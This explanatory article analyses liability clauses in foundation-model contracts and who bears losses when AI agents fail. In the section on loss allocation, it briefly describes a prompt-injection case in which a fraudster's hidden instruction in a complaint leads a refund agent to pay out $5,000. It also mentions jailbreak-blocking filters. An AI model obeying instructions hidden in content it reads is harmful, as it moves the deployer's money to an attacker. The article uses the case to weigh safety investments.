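# Warranties and Indemnities in Foundation Model Contracts, and Who Is Left to Invest in Safety

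## Who signs these contracts and what the clauses mean

A foundation model is a large AI model that its maker trains on broad data and that other companies adapt to many products, from customer-service chatbots to coding tools. Most of those companies rent access to a model instead of training their own, usually under a standard contract that largely determines who bears the loss if the product fails. It does this through warranties, disclaimers, indemnities and liability caps, which are all common in software contracts. These clauses matter more when the product is an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as making purchases, sending messages or changing code, because an agent can lose money before anyone has read its output.

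### The chain from provider to outsider

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to answer complaints and pay refunds. The provider is the company that trained the underlying model and sells access to it. The deployer is the business that uses the model, in this case the shop, and the provider's contract calls it the "customer". End users are the shoppers who write to the agent. An outsider is anyone the agent harms who has no contract with either company, such as a stranger whose bank account it debits by mistake.

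In the simplest case, the shop buys directly from the model's maker. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are an agreement between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a business customer, which may use Claude to power products for its own customers and end users. Those customers and users are not parties to the agreement, and any contract they have is with the shop. The shop is responsible to Anthropic for all activity under its account, so if a shopper misuses the agent, the shop is responsible first.

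Many deployers instead buy through a cloud company, and then they can't tell from the model's name who the other party to the contract is. On Bedrock, the model-rental service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic sells Claude itself and the buyer accepts Anthropic's terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. The buyer also has a contract with AWS for the cloud account. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* add that Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud platform, so a deployer whose agent fails may first have to establish which company's service failed. AWS is the seller of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but Alibaba's licence also applies.

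Microsoft also has two arrangements for Claude. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, Anthropic is a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf, and Microsoft applies its own product terms and copyright commitment. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, Anthropic runs the model and is responsible for service levels, according to Microsoft.

An application vendor sells a finished product built on someone else's model, which adds another contract to the chain. If the shop buys its refund agent ready-made, it may have a contract only with the vendor, while the vendor has one with the provider or a cloud company. If the vendor promises the shop more than the provider promised the vendor, the vendor is responsible for the difference. It can avoid this through flow-down, which means passing a promise or duty from one contract in the chain into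 the next. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) are a minimal example, in which the software company refers its customers to AWS's service terms and the model makers' terms.

Flow-down terms can also reach end users. Under Microsoft's *Model specific terms*, a customer that builds an application on Black Forest Labs models must bind its end users to an enforceable agreement. Black Forest Labs can enforce the terms even though Microsoft is the seller. By contrast, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement gives no rights to anyone except OpenAI and the customer.

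The outsider has no contract with the shop or the provider, and so cannot sue on the provider's promises to the shop. But the outsider has not agreed to the liability cap either, and can bring a claim under general law, such as negligence, against the shop, the provider or both. The contract between the shop and the provider then affects how they divide the cost.

### The documents that make up one agreement

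A deployer that has read the main terms has usually read only part of its contract. The main terms incorporate several other documents:

- Service-specific terms, with extra rules for particular products or features.
- An acceptable-use policy, the provider's list of forbidden uses and required precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI call theirs usage policies.
- An order form, which records what the customer bought, at what price and for how long, and may hold special terms.
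- A data processing addendum on personal data, and often a price list.

Microsoft assembles its contracts in much the same way. The Microsoft Customer Agreement consists of general terms, a data protection addendum, product terms, service-level agreements and any further terms Microsoft presents when the customer orders.

When two documents conflict, the narrower one tends to take precedence. OpenAI's May 2025 text ranks the order form first, then the service-specific terms, then the main agreement, then the policies. Anthropic's service-specific terms likewise override its main terms for the services they cover. In its Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) ranks its service terms above the main document, and the main document above its other policies. Some software vendors instead place their main agreement above the order form.

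The ranking matters because a product-specific page can remove protections that the main agreement grants. Anthropic's main terms contain an indemnity, for instance, but its service-specific terms remove any obligation to provide one for beta services and limit Anthropic's liability for them to $1,000 or the last year's fees, whichever is less. Someone reviewing a contract for an agent should therefore read the service-specific terms early. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November 2026, make users of its agentic features responsible for the actions those features take. A deployer that ignores the acceptable-use policy is still in breach despite the policy's low rank, because the ranking only decides which text prevails in a conflict.

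A document's date matters as much as its rank within the contract, because the text that applies after a failure is the version that bound the customer when the failure happened, which may be older than the one on the website. AWS can change its agreement with immediate effect by posting a new version, while Anthropic's changes generally take effect 30 days after posting. In its May 2025 text, OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes it judges material, and most later updates do not apply to order forms that both sides have signed. OpenAI has since replaced that text for new business customers with an agreement effective 1 January 2026, according to the header recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms.

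### Commercial terms, consumer terms and open-weight licences

The terms discussed so far are commercial. Providers have separate contracts for individuals, and the user's account determines which contract applies. Anthropic places its Free, Pro and Max plans under consumer terms, and its programming interface and its Team and Enterprise plans under commercial terms. The terms for Claude Code, its coding agent, depend on which plan the user has logged in with. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* similarly separate services for individuals from services for businesses and developers.

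Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract with the individual user. If the shop's support manager handles refunds through a personal Pro subscription, the shop probably has no contract with Anthropic for that work, and so no claim to the indemnity that Anthropic gives its business customers.

The provider of an open-weight model publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and anyone who accepts the licence can run them. The licence is mainly a permission to copy and use the model. Typically the deployer pays the model's maker nothing and receives no service from it, so there is little for a warranty to cover and there are no fees from which to calculate a liability cap. A deployer that runs the model on its own machines has, in practice, no upstream supplier to claim against. If it rents the same model from a cloud company, it does have a contract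 with that company, though AWS, for one, disclaims all warranties on third-party content.

### What each clause does

The table applies each type of clause to the furniture shop. The figures and events are invented.

| Clause | Meaning | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | A promise that something about the service is true; breach gives a claim for damages | The provider promises that the service matches its documentation, the agent exceeds a spending limit that the documentation describes as binding, and the shop claims damages. |
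| Disclaimer | Removes warranties that the law would otherwise imply, typically by selling the service "as is" | The agent misreads the returns policy, and the shop cannot argue that the model was unfit for handling refunds. |
| Indemnity | A promise to pay the judgment or settlement on someone else's claim | A photographer wins a copyright case against the shop over a picture the agent generated, and the provider pays the award. |
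| Duty to defend | A promise to conduct the defence against that claim and pay for it | The provider hires the lawyers when the photographer sues, and bears their fees even if the photographer loses. |
| Liability cap | The most that one party can owe the other | The shop loses $300,000 to mistaken refunds but paid only $40,000 in fees over the last twelve months, so it can recover no more than $40,000. |
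| Exclusion of consequential damages | Bars recovery of losses that follow indirectly from a breach, such as lost profits | Angry reviews drive buyers away for a month, and the shop cannot claim the profit it would have made from them. |

A cap limits how much a customer can recover but doesn't entitle it to any money. The shop in the table can recover up to $40,000 only if it first shows that the provider broke a promise or a legal duty, and a broad disclaimer may leave it with no broken promise to cite. The two clauses therefore need to be read together, and the disclaimer often limits recovery more than the cap does.

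Lawyers often use "indemnity" for both the promise to defend and the promise to pay, and many contracts combine them. Anthropic makes the two promises separately in its terms, agreeing to defend the customer and to indemnify it for a judgment or an approved settlement. A party that accepts a defence gives up control of the case, because whoever defends chooses the lawyers and the strategy and conducts the settlement talks. Under Anthropic's terms, the defended party can still refuse a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation, as long as its refusal is not unreasonable.

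The line between direct and consequential damages is less firm than it appears in the table. Lost profits are the standard example of an excluded loss, and Anthropic's exclusion lists them. The mistaken refunds are harder to classify. The shop would call them the immediate result of the failure, while the provider could reply that they followed from the shop's decision to let a model move money. Most of these contracts do not address the point.

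### The deployer's own loss and other people's claims

When an agent fails, the shop may lose its own money, for example by paying refunds it did not owe, or a third party may sue it. Different clauses apply to each case. In its definitions, OpenAI distinguishes a "Dispute", which is a claim by one of the parties, from a "Claim", which means legal proceedings that a third party has filed.

The shop's recovery for its own loss depends on the warranties and is limited by the disclaimer, the exclusion of consequential damages and the cap. If a third party brings a claim, the shop relies on the indemnity, which can protect it far better. Anthropic, for example, exempts indemnity obligations from its cap, so it could have to pay a copyright judgment many times larger than the shop's fees.

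Provider indemnities cover only certain claims, chiefly those about intellectual property. Suppose the stranger whose account the agent debited sues the shop and wins. Although this is a third party's claim, it has nothing to do with copyright, so the provider's indemnity does not cover it and the shop must pay. The shop may then seek recourse, which means recovering some or all of that payment from another party that shares responsibility. If it does so under its contract with the provider, its claim is subject to the same warranties, disclaimer and cap as a claim for its own losses.

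Customers also indemnify providers. If the stranger sues the provider instead, the provider may be entitled to pass the claim on to the shop. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, the customer must cover claims related to its own applications, whether or not it misused the model. A deployer therefore has to work out, for any failure, who lost money, whom that person would sue, and which indemnity, if any, covers the suit.

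### Where the loss goes, and the reason to prevent it

A clause that shifts a loss from one party to another also shifts the incentive to prevent it. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a complaint and the agent obeys it by refunding $5,000. The provider could have trained the model to resist such instructions better. The shop could have limited automatic refunds to $200 and had an employee approve anything larger. Both measures are safety investments, meaning spending that lowers the chance or size of harm. If the contract makes the shop bear the $5,000 loss, the shop has a good reason to set the limit. The provider has a weaker reason to improve the model, and that reason comes mostly from outside the contract, such as the fear of losing customers.

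That result may be sensible where the shop can take a cheap and effective precaution, but it is a poor one where the fault lies inside the model and the shop can neither see nor repair it. Economists call the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider, and the test for each of these clauses is whether it shifts the loss to that party.

### Standard terms and negotiated ones

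Published terms are a default that small deployers generally accept, but large customers often negotiate, and the standard documents allow for this. OpenAI's service terms apply to customers under its published agreements or any other agreement they have with the company, and Anthropic's main terms allow amendments that both parties sign. Negotiated terms rarely become public. ServiceNow, a large application vendor, signed a three-year contract with OpenAI in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms, so it is unknown whether ServiceNow obtained a higher cap or a wider indemnity.

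OpenAI's Services Agreement for US government buyers, with an approval date of 30 April 2026, is a rare public example of altered terms. It drops the customer's indemnity. Instead, the customer warrants, among other things, that its applications will not give rise to third-party claims against OpenAI. The warranty covers much the same risk, but the agreement's liability cap applies to warranties and not to indemnities. A government customer in breach therefore seems to owe at most twelve months' fees, barring gross negligence or wilful misconduct, while a private customer on the May 2025 terms has no such limit. OpenAI attributes the changes to procurement law, so they are weak evidence of what a bank or a hospital group could obtain by bargaining. Public documents show fairly well what small deployers have agreed to, but they reveal much less about the largest customers, which may run the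 most consequential agents.

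## Reading the warranties, disclaimers and liability caps

A deployer that wants to recover its own loss from the provider should first identify a broken promise or legal duty, then check whether the contract allows claims for that kind of loss, and only then consider the cap. Many claims fail before the cap becomes relevant.

### Anthropic's terms, clause by clause

Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service, as posted on its site on 23 November 2026, cover warranties, disclaimers and liability caps in section L. The warranties are in L.1. Anthropic and the customer each warrant that they have authority to enter into the contract and that doing so breaks none of their own corporate rules. Neither promise concerns the model. The customer also warrants that it has the rights and permissions to submit its inputs, so it promises more under L.1 than Anthropic does.

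Section L.2 disclaims warranties on both the service and its outputs. Of the implied warranties it removes, merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose matter most to a deployer. Merchantability means that a product is fit for its ordinary use. Fitness for a particular purpose can arise when a seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer relies on the seller's judgment. Anthropic also disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate, complete or error-free.

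The disclaimer has an exception for anything the terms expressly promise, so the reader has to search the rest of the document for promises. There are several:

- Anthropic will comply with the laws that apply to its provision of the service (D.1).
- It may not train models on the customer's inputs and outputs (B).
- It will protect the customer's content with at least reasonable care and use it only to perform the contract (E).
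- It will process submitted data under its data processing addendum (C).
- It will give 30 days' notice before ending the contract without cause (I.2).

These promises cover how Anthropic runs its business and handles data, not how well the model performs. Section D.3 makes the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its use and where a human should review them.

The furniture shop cannot cite a broken promise over its $300,000 in mistaken refunds, because Anthropic never promised that the model would read a returns policy correctly. If Anthropic instead carelessly exposed the shop's file of customer complaints, it would breach section E, and the shop would have a claim.

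Section L.3 then limits the claim in two ways. First, it excludes consequential and indirect damages, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, and the cost of buying a substitute service. The shop therefore could not recover the sales it lost when customers left after the leak. It could try to recover the cost of writing to the affected shoppers if it could show that this cost followed directly from the breach.

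The second limit is the liability cap, which equals the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer has paid for only two months, the cap is two months' fees. The cap applies to both parties, so it also limits the customer's liability for breaching the contract. It does not apply to indemnities.

Anthropic applies both limits to claims for negligence and strict product liability, so a customer cannot avoid them by suing on either basis. The section makes no exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but it applies only as far as the law permits, and the law may require one.

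The dispute process further reduces the value of small claims. An Anthropic customer must try to settle informally for up to 45 days and then go to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for others. If the shop had paid $1,200 in fees, bringing a claim would probably cost more than it could recover.

### Why the disclaimer can matter more than the cap

Let *D* be the damages of a permitted kind that the shop can prove, and *C* the cap. If the provider broke a promise or a legal duty, the shop can recover at most the smaller of *D* and *C*. If the provider broke neither, the shop recovers nothing, whatever the cap.

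Assuming for now that the mistaken refunds count as direct damages, *D* is $300,000 and *C* is $40,000, the shop's fees for the year. If the shop persuades Anthropic to raise the cap tenfold to $400,000 but leaves the disclaimer alone, it still recovers nothing, because Anthropic has broken no promise. If it instead keeps the old cap but obtains a warranty that the agent will follow written spending limits, it could recover $40,000 if the agent broke such a limit. With both changes, it could recover the full $300,000. A deployer that negotiates only the cap may therefore pay for a higher one and still be unable to recover anything.

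The disclaimer removes warranties but leaves room for a negligence claim, which does not depend on a warranty. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence, which would be pointless if no such claim could succeed. The shop could argue that Anthropic was careless in training or testing the model, but it would have to prove the carelessness, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between businesses that have a contract. The argument is a fallback that a deployer should not count on when deciding how much risk to take.

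### What other business contracts add or remove

Unlike Anthropic's terms, OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement warrants that the services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defines to include material OpenAI makes publicly available. A customer can therefore point to a specific, testable statement in the documentation, such as a binding spending limit, and show that the service did not match it. If the agent stayed within the limit but refunded the wrong people, the shop would have no claim under this warranty.

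The warranty applies only when the customer uses the service as the agreement requires, so a deployer that breaches the usage policies may lose it. OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for "Customer Content", which includes the model's output. The warranty is therefore most useful for functions around the model, such as access controls, logging or output formats, and much less useful for the model's judgment.

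OpenAI's exceptions also differ from Anthropic's. Its cap, again the amount paid over 12 months, does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If OpenAI breaches its security commitments or either party breaches confidentiality, the injured party can claim consequential damages, but only up to the cap. A deployer whose data leaked in such a breach could claim lost profits from OpenAI, up to a year's fees, whereas Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits.

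ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), which last captured OpenAI's newer agreement on 21 October 2026, still shows a 12-month liability cap and an exclusion of consequential damages. The exceptions to the cap are worded as before, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). Customers on the newer text have reason to check that it also contains the documentation warranty, the clause most likely to support a claim.

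The label on a feature can matter more than any of these terms. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, which include anything it calls a preview, early access or evaluation. Anthropic sets a lower liability cap for beta services, so customers can still claim something. In May 2026, Google Cloud (2026) clarified that using an unfinished component of a finished product does not cancel Google's unrelated commitments for the rest of the product.

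Google Cloud's cap also equals 12 months' fees, but it counts only fees for the family of services that caused the loss. A company's spending on Google's office software, for example, doesn't raise its cap for cloud services. For free services, the cap is $5,000, according to a copy of the clause kept by ConductAtlas.

One provider may also have several contracts with the same business. A shop that sends its product listings to OpenAI does so under the *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which limit OpenAI's liability to $1,000. If the shop also runs its refund agent on an OpenAI model, its contracts with OpenAI contain two liability caps, and where the failure occurred determines which one applies.

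A provider can also exclude liability for a whole activity. Thinking Machines Lab sells a service for fine-tuning models, in which customers train an existing model further on their own data. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) exclude any responsibility or liability for creating a fine-tuned model. For another company's model, the terms limit Thinking Machines Lab's liability to making the model available. The exclusion for fine-tuning has some logic because the customer chooses the training data, but a defect in the training service could also produce a faulty model.

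Open-weight licences are at the far end of this range. The Apache License 2.0, which many open-weight models use, provides the software "as is" and excludes contributors' liability for damages unless the law requires it or they agree to it in writing. It also lets anyone who redistributes the software sell a warranty at their own risk. A deployer that wants a warranty on an open model can therefore try to buy one from the company that hosts it.

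### What consumers accept

Individuals get even less protection. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT as they would apply to a person in the European Union. They archived 21 documents on 6 November 2025 and coded them using 59 questions. Two people coded each service separately. In 86 cases they disagreed or one had missed something, and an adjudicator with experience of legal terms settled the answer with them.

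None of the six services offered any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy, and all disclaimed warranties. All except Google used "as is" wording. All six could change the service without notice, although they gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms. They all made the user liable for outputs and accepted no liability for them as a provider.

DeepSeek's terms were the harshest. They had the only "as is" disclaimer that wasn't limited to what applicable law allows, and they applied Chinese law wherever the user lived. Pandit and colleagues consider that choice of law unfair under EU consumer rules and describe several other common clauses as potentially unfair.

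The study covers contracts, not what happened to users who complained, so it cannot show how often providers relied on a disclaimer. Some of the terms have since changed. The findings matter to a deployer mainly where staff do company work on personal accounts.

The table compares the contracts discussed so far. The consumer rows show the terms an individual user accepts, and a business customer of the same company may have better ones.

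| Contract | Date of text | Terms that decide recovery for the customer's own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Copy of 23 November 2026 | No performance warranty; cap of 12 months' fees, lifted only for indemnities |
| OpenAI, Services Agreement | May 2025 | Warranty that the service matches its documentation; cap of 12 months' fees, lifted for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
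| OpenAI, beta services | May 2025 | No liability |
| OpenAI, merchant feed | Undated | Cap of $1,000 |
| Google Cloud | ConductAtlas records 1 June 2026 | Cap of 12 months' fees for the family of services concerned; $5,000 for free services |
| AWS, Customer Agreement | 2026 | No warranty on third-party content |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 10 January 2026 | No liability for creating fine-tuned models |
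| Microsoft Copilot, consumer | 6 November 2025 | "As is"; user liable for outputs |
| Mistral Le Chat, consumer | 6 November 2025 | "As is"; user liable for outputs |
| DeepSeek, consumer | 6 November 2025 | "As is", with no qualification for applicable law; user liable for outputs; Chinese law applies |
| Apache License 2.0 | January 2004 | "As is"; no liability for damages unless the law requires it or a party agrees to it in writing |

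### How AI vendors compare with other software vendors

A handful of large providers may not represent the market. The most cited figures on the wider market come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Mack, 2025) presents them on Stanford Law School's website. The comparison group is software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet.

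| Term in the contract | AI vendors | SaaS vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies the customer for intellectual property claims | 33% | No figure given |

The 88% in Mack's article is the share of AI vendors that impose a liability cap of any size. Some later accounts present it as the share that cap liability at one month's fees, a figure the article does not report. Mack writes that the caps often fall below industry norms but gives no amounts to support this.

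The article also gives no sample size. Mack describes the AI contracts as "a sampling" and credits TermScout with access to data from thousands of IT agreements, but does not state how many came from AI vendors. The smallest sample that would produce all the percentages for AI vendors, including the 92% that claim broad rights to use customer data, is 24 contracts. The real sample may be far larger, but if it was 24, the difference between 88% and 81% amounts to fewer than two contracts and could easily be chance.

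The gap in documentation warranties is more convincing. If 42% of all vendors gave that warranty, a random draw of 24 contracts would include four or fewer with it less than one time in a hundred, and a larger sample would make chance an even less likely explanation. But the sample may not have been random, since TermScout may rate an unusual set of vendors. It is also unclear how many of these vendors train foundation models and how many sell products built on them.

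If the figures are roughly right, AI vendors differ from other software vendors mainly in what they promise, and much less in whether they cap their own liability. The large providers look somewhat better than this sample. Anthropic and OpenAI both cap the customer's liability, which most AI vendors in the sample did not. OpenAI gives a documentation warranty, which only 17% of the sample did, and Anthropic's promise to obey the laws that apply to its service resembles the other commitment that only 17% made.

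### The providers' case for disclaimers

Providers have three main arguments for promising so little: they cannot predict what a model will produce, they do not know how customers will use it, and they charge too little to insure the results.

Unpredictable output is the most familiar of these. A model can answer a question correctly many times and fail when it is rephrased, so a provider that promised accurate output every time would know it was going to break that promise. Mack reports that vendors make this argument against rigid warranties. It is a good reason to refuse a guarantee of accuracy, but it does not rule out narrower promises. A provider could warrant an error rate on an agreed test, or that a permission setting works as described. OpenAI's documentation warranty is an example of a limited promise about a service that relies on an unpredictable model.

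There is also reason to doubt that unpredictability explains the standard wording. OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023 disclaimed any warranty that content would be accurate or that defects would be corrected. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) records that the text current in July 2026 still did, although models had improved greatly in between. The same record lists similar disclaimers at 292 of the 352 companies it tracks, including Netflix, which does not warrant picture quality. The category is broad, but the count suggests that AI providers adopted a common practice in the software industry.

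The argument from unknown uses is stronger. The same model may draft a birthday message for one customer and approve loans for another, and an identical error could cost the first nothing and the second millions. The customer knows how it is using the model, but the provider usually doesn't. This supports excluding consequential damages and capping liability, because both protect the provider from losses whose size depends on the customer's business. It is a weaker reason to refuse any promise about the model itself, such as that it will respect a documented permission setting, because such a promise means the same thing in every use.

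Price is the easiest argument to quantify. Suppose the refund agent has a 5% chance each year of causing the $300,000 loss. Covering it in full would cost the provider an average of $15,000 a year, more than a third of the shop's $40,000 in fees, before allowing for administration or for shops that grow careless once they have cover. Many customers would prefer a lower price to full cover. Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene, lawyers at the firm Goodwin, write in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that customers can choose more expensive enterprise options with higher caps.

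The published terms only partly fit this argument. Pandit and colleagues found that consumer services presented the same terms to free and paying users, so subscribers got no stronger promise of quality for their money. Google Cloud's liability limit can even be lower for a paying customer than for a free user. A customer that paid $1,200 for a service over the past year can recover at most $1,200, while the limit for a free service is $5,000.

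Price also justifies a cap better than it justifies a complete disclaimer. With the existing cap in place, a warranty could cost the provider no more than the shop's $40,000 in fees, or an average of $2,000 a year at a 5% chance of failure. The provider's best reply is that a single defect in a widely used model could affect thousands of deployers in the same week, and if each claimed up to its cap, the provider could owe close to a full year's revenue. A lower cap for warranty claims, or the service credits that Mack suggests as a remedy, would limit that risk and still give the deployer something to claim when the model fails.

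## Reading the copyright indemnities and their conditions

Providers disclaim responsibility for almost everything a model produces, but copyright is a large exception. If a third party sues a business customer, alleging that the model's output copied a protected work, the largest providers generally promise to defend the case and pay any resulting settlement or judgment. Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS also lift their liability caps for that promise. However, an ordinary agent can fail to meet several of the promise's conditions.

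### How providers came to accept the risk

In its terms of 28 August 2023, OpenAI promised to indemnify business customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, but excluded claims arising from "Customer Content", which meant the customer's inputs and the model's outputs. A customer therefore had no protection if an output copied someone's article. The customer also had to indemnify OpenAI for claims about Customer Content. The liability cap made no exception for indemnities, so OpenAI's promise was normally worth a year's fees at most.

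Eleven weeks later OpenAI reversed most of this. Its terms of 14 November 2023 replaced the exclusion for Customer Content with a narrower one for the customer's inputs and any training data the customer supplied. Other exclusions remained, including those for combinations with other companies' products and for claims that would not have arisen without the customer's application. The indemnity that customers gave OpenAI no longer named outputs. The new terms also expressly covered claims about the data OpenAI had used for training and removed the cap for indemnities. A customer paying $40,000 a year that lost a $2 million case over the service itself could have recovered $40,000 under the August terms and the full $2 million under the November terms.

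Microsoft and Google made similar promises that year. Microsoft agreed to defend customers of its paid Copilot assistants. It then extended the commitment to Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models, but only for customers who had put its required guardrails in place. On 12 October, Suggs and Venables (2023) announced two indemnities on behalf of Google Cloud in *Shared fate*. One covered generated output, and the other, which they described as a clarification of existing protection, covered Google's use of training data. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* pointed out that free users and pre-release products were not covered.

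Anthropic's January 2024 terms covered paid use, training data and outputs, again without a cap. Their list of exclusions is almost identical to today's. Anthropic therefore settled the wording before agents became common, and it now applies to software that routinely calls other companies' tools.

### What the current promises cover

Section K.1 of Anthropic's commercial terms covers claims about the service and claims about its outputs. A publisher might sue the furniture shop for using a model trained on the publisher's books, even if the agent never repeated a line of them. Or a rival might sue because the agent wrote a product description that matched the rival's catalogue. In either case Anthropic's duties to defend and to pay would apply, but would not cover the shop's own costs, such as rewriting its product pages. The shop must report the claim promptly and cooperate, and Anthropic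 can withdraw if the shop's failure to do so seriously harms the defence.

Section 1(a) of OpenAI's service terms, dated 13 November 2026, covers any claim that a customer's use or distribution of output infringes intellectual property. Customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare get the same promise. The cheaper ChatGPT Business plan appears in the same part of the document, but not in the output indemnity. OpenAI excludes beta services and Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. The indemnity would not protect a shop that used such a voice for its telephone agent if a voice actor claimed the voice was an imitation of theirs.

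The other large providers make comparable promises but attach different safeguards. The table uses the Google clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

| Provider | Output covered | Safeguards the customer must keep | Date of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid use of its services | None by name, but the customer must comply with the terms | Copy of 23 November 2026 |
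| OpenAI | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Any relevant citation, filtering and safety features | 13 November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Paid Copilots, Azure OpenAI Service, Copilot Studio | Where the customer configures the service: instructions, testing and filters | Copy with requirements up to May 2024; revised March 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Listed paid services that use only Google's models | Source citations, filters, instructions and other tools | Clause undated |
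| AWS | Listed services of Amazon's own | Available filters and tools, instructions, and sufficient records | May 2026 |

Microsoft sets the most detailed conditions. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires a customer that builds on Azure OpenAI Service to include a metaprompt, a standing instruction telling the model to avoid copyright infringement. The customer must also test its application for copied material, deal with any significant copying and keep the test report. For open-ended text generation, it must run two filters, one to block known protected text and one to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. A customer that makes a claim must prove that it met every requirement. Copilots whose safety systems the customer cannot change are exempt.

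The deployer also has to check whose model it is using. AWS's indemnity covers Amazon's own services, such as its Nova models, but AWS treats other companies' models on Bedrock as third-party content. Google's clause requires the service to use only Google's models. A deployer that runs Claude through either company must therefore look to Anthropic's terms for this protection. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a customer that connects an external model loses cover for that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards, according to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) by SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy. SAMexpert also found that Microsoft's June 2026 terms no longer included the sentence naming Copilot Studio as a covered product, although the separate page of required safeguards still covered it.

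An indemnity may also protect an application vendor without protecting the vendor's customers. Anthropic's covers its customer and the customer's personnel, successors and assigns, but not the customer's own customers. If the shop buys a ready-made agent built on Anthropic's model, Anthropic protects the vendor, and the shop has only what the vendor promises. IPsoft's *generative ai* terms, for example, exclude claims about infringing output from the vendor's indemnity. Mack's figures on AI vendors suggest that this gap is common.

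### How an ordinary agent can lose the cover

OpenAI's output indemnity does not apply in six situations:

- The customer or its end users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe.
- They disabled, ignored or did not use relevant citation, filtering or safety features.
- Someone modified or transformed the output, or used it in combination with products or services from outside OpenAI.
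- They had no right to use the input or fine-tuning files that produced the output.
- The claim concerns a trademark or related right and arises from use of the output in trade.
- The output comes from content in a third party's offering.

Anthropic's exclusions in K.3 are much the same but do not mention filters. They add patented inventions contained in an output and also exclude claims arising from the customer's violation of law or breach of the agreement. Read literally, the exclusion for violations of law could defeat the whole indemnity, because copyright infringement is itself unlawful. An arbitrator would probably reject a reading that left the indemnity covering so little.

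A small difference in wording may matter more than the lists of exclusions. Anthropic's exclusions apply "to the extent" that a claim arises from the excluded conduct, so the conduct must have helped cause the claim. OpenAI's apply "where" the conduct occurred. Suppose the shop crops a generated picture of a sofa and a photographer proves that the picture copied a photograph. The cropping did not cause the copying, so under wording like Anthropic's the shop should keep its cover. Under OpenAI's wording the output "was modified", so the shop's cover depends on OpenAI or an arbitrator ignoring a harmless edit. Google's clause raises a similar problem because it covers only "unmodified" output. Many businesses edit a model's output before publishing it, and the providers themselves advise human review, so a careful deployer may weaken its cover by correcting a draft.

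**Retrieval** needs a separate check because many support agents search a store of documents and add what they find to the model's input. If the shop's agent retrieves three pages of an assembly guide that the shop had no licence to copy and sends them to a shopper, Anthropic can rely on its exclusion for customer data and OpenAI on its exclusion for unlicensed inputs. Microsoft also makes customers responsible for having sufficient rights to the data they use to ground a model. That is reasonable because the shop chose the documents.

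Pages that the agent finds on the web are harder to classify because the shop did not choose them and the provider did not write them. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its outputs with content it did not provide. OpenAI excludes content from third-party offerings and warns that material retrieved through a connected app may be subject to that app's terms. A provider's own search tool may offer better protection. Google Cloud (2026) lists its Google Search grounding feature, which bases answers on search results, as an indemnified service.

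Agents also depend on tools from other companies. The shop's agent might draft a description with an OpenAI model, add a picture from another company's image generator and publish both through a third firm's website software. This is a combination with outside products on almost any reading, even though the website software contributed nothing to the copying. Each model provider could also argue that the other's model produced the infringing part, so the shop would need records showing which model produced what.

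Coding agents raise the same problem more often, because they usually insert new code into files that already contain other people's work. OpenAI warns that generated code may be subject to open-source licences. Microsoft requires customers who use GitHub's coding tools either to block suggestions that match public code or to comply with the licence the tool cites. Anthropic's patent exclusion also matters to a company that develops software on a Claude model, because code can implement a patented method without copying any text.

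Azure OpenAI lets customers reduce the delay from filtering by running a filter asynchronously, so text reaches the user before the check finishes. If the filter later flags the text as protected, Microsoft's indemnity does not cover it, although code stays covered if the customer complies with the cited licence. A person drafting an advertisement could delete the flagged paragraph, but a shop's agent may already have emailed it to 500 shoppers. The shop can avoid this by making the agent wait for the filter before sending anything.

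The knowledge exclusion is more likely to apply when an agent serves the public. OpenAI's version includes what end users knew, so a shop could lose its cover if a shopper deliberately asks for a famous cartoon character on a cushion. Anthropic, Google and AWS refer only to what the customer knew or should have known. Google and AWS also exclude continued use of an output after the customer is notified of a claim or told to stop using it. A shop whose agent republishes its product pages every night therefore needs a way to remove one item and keep it off the site.

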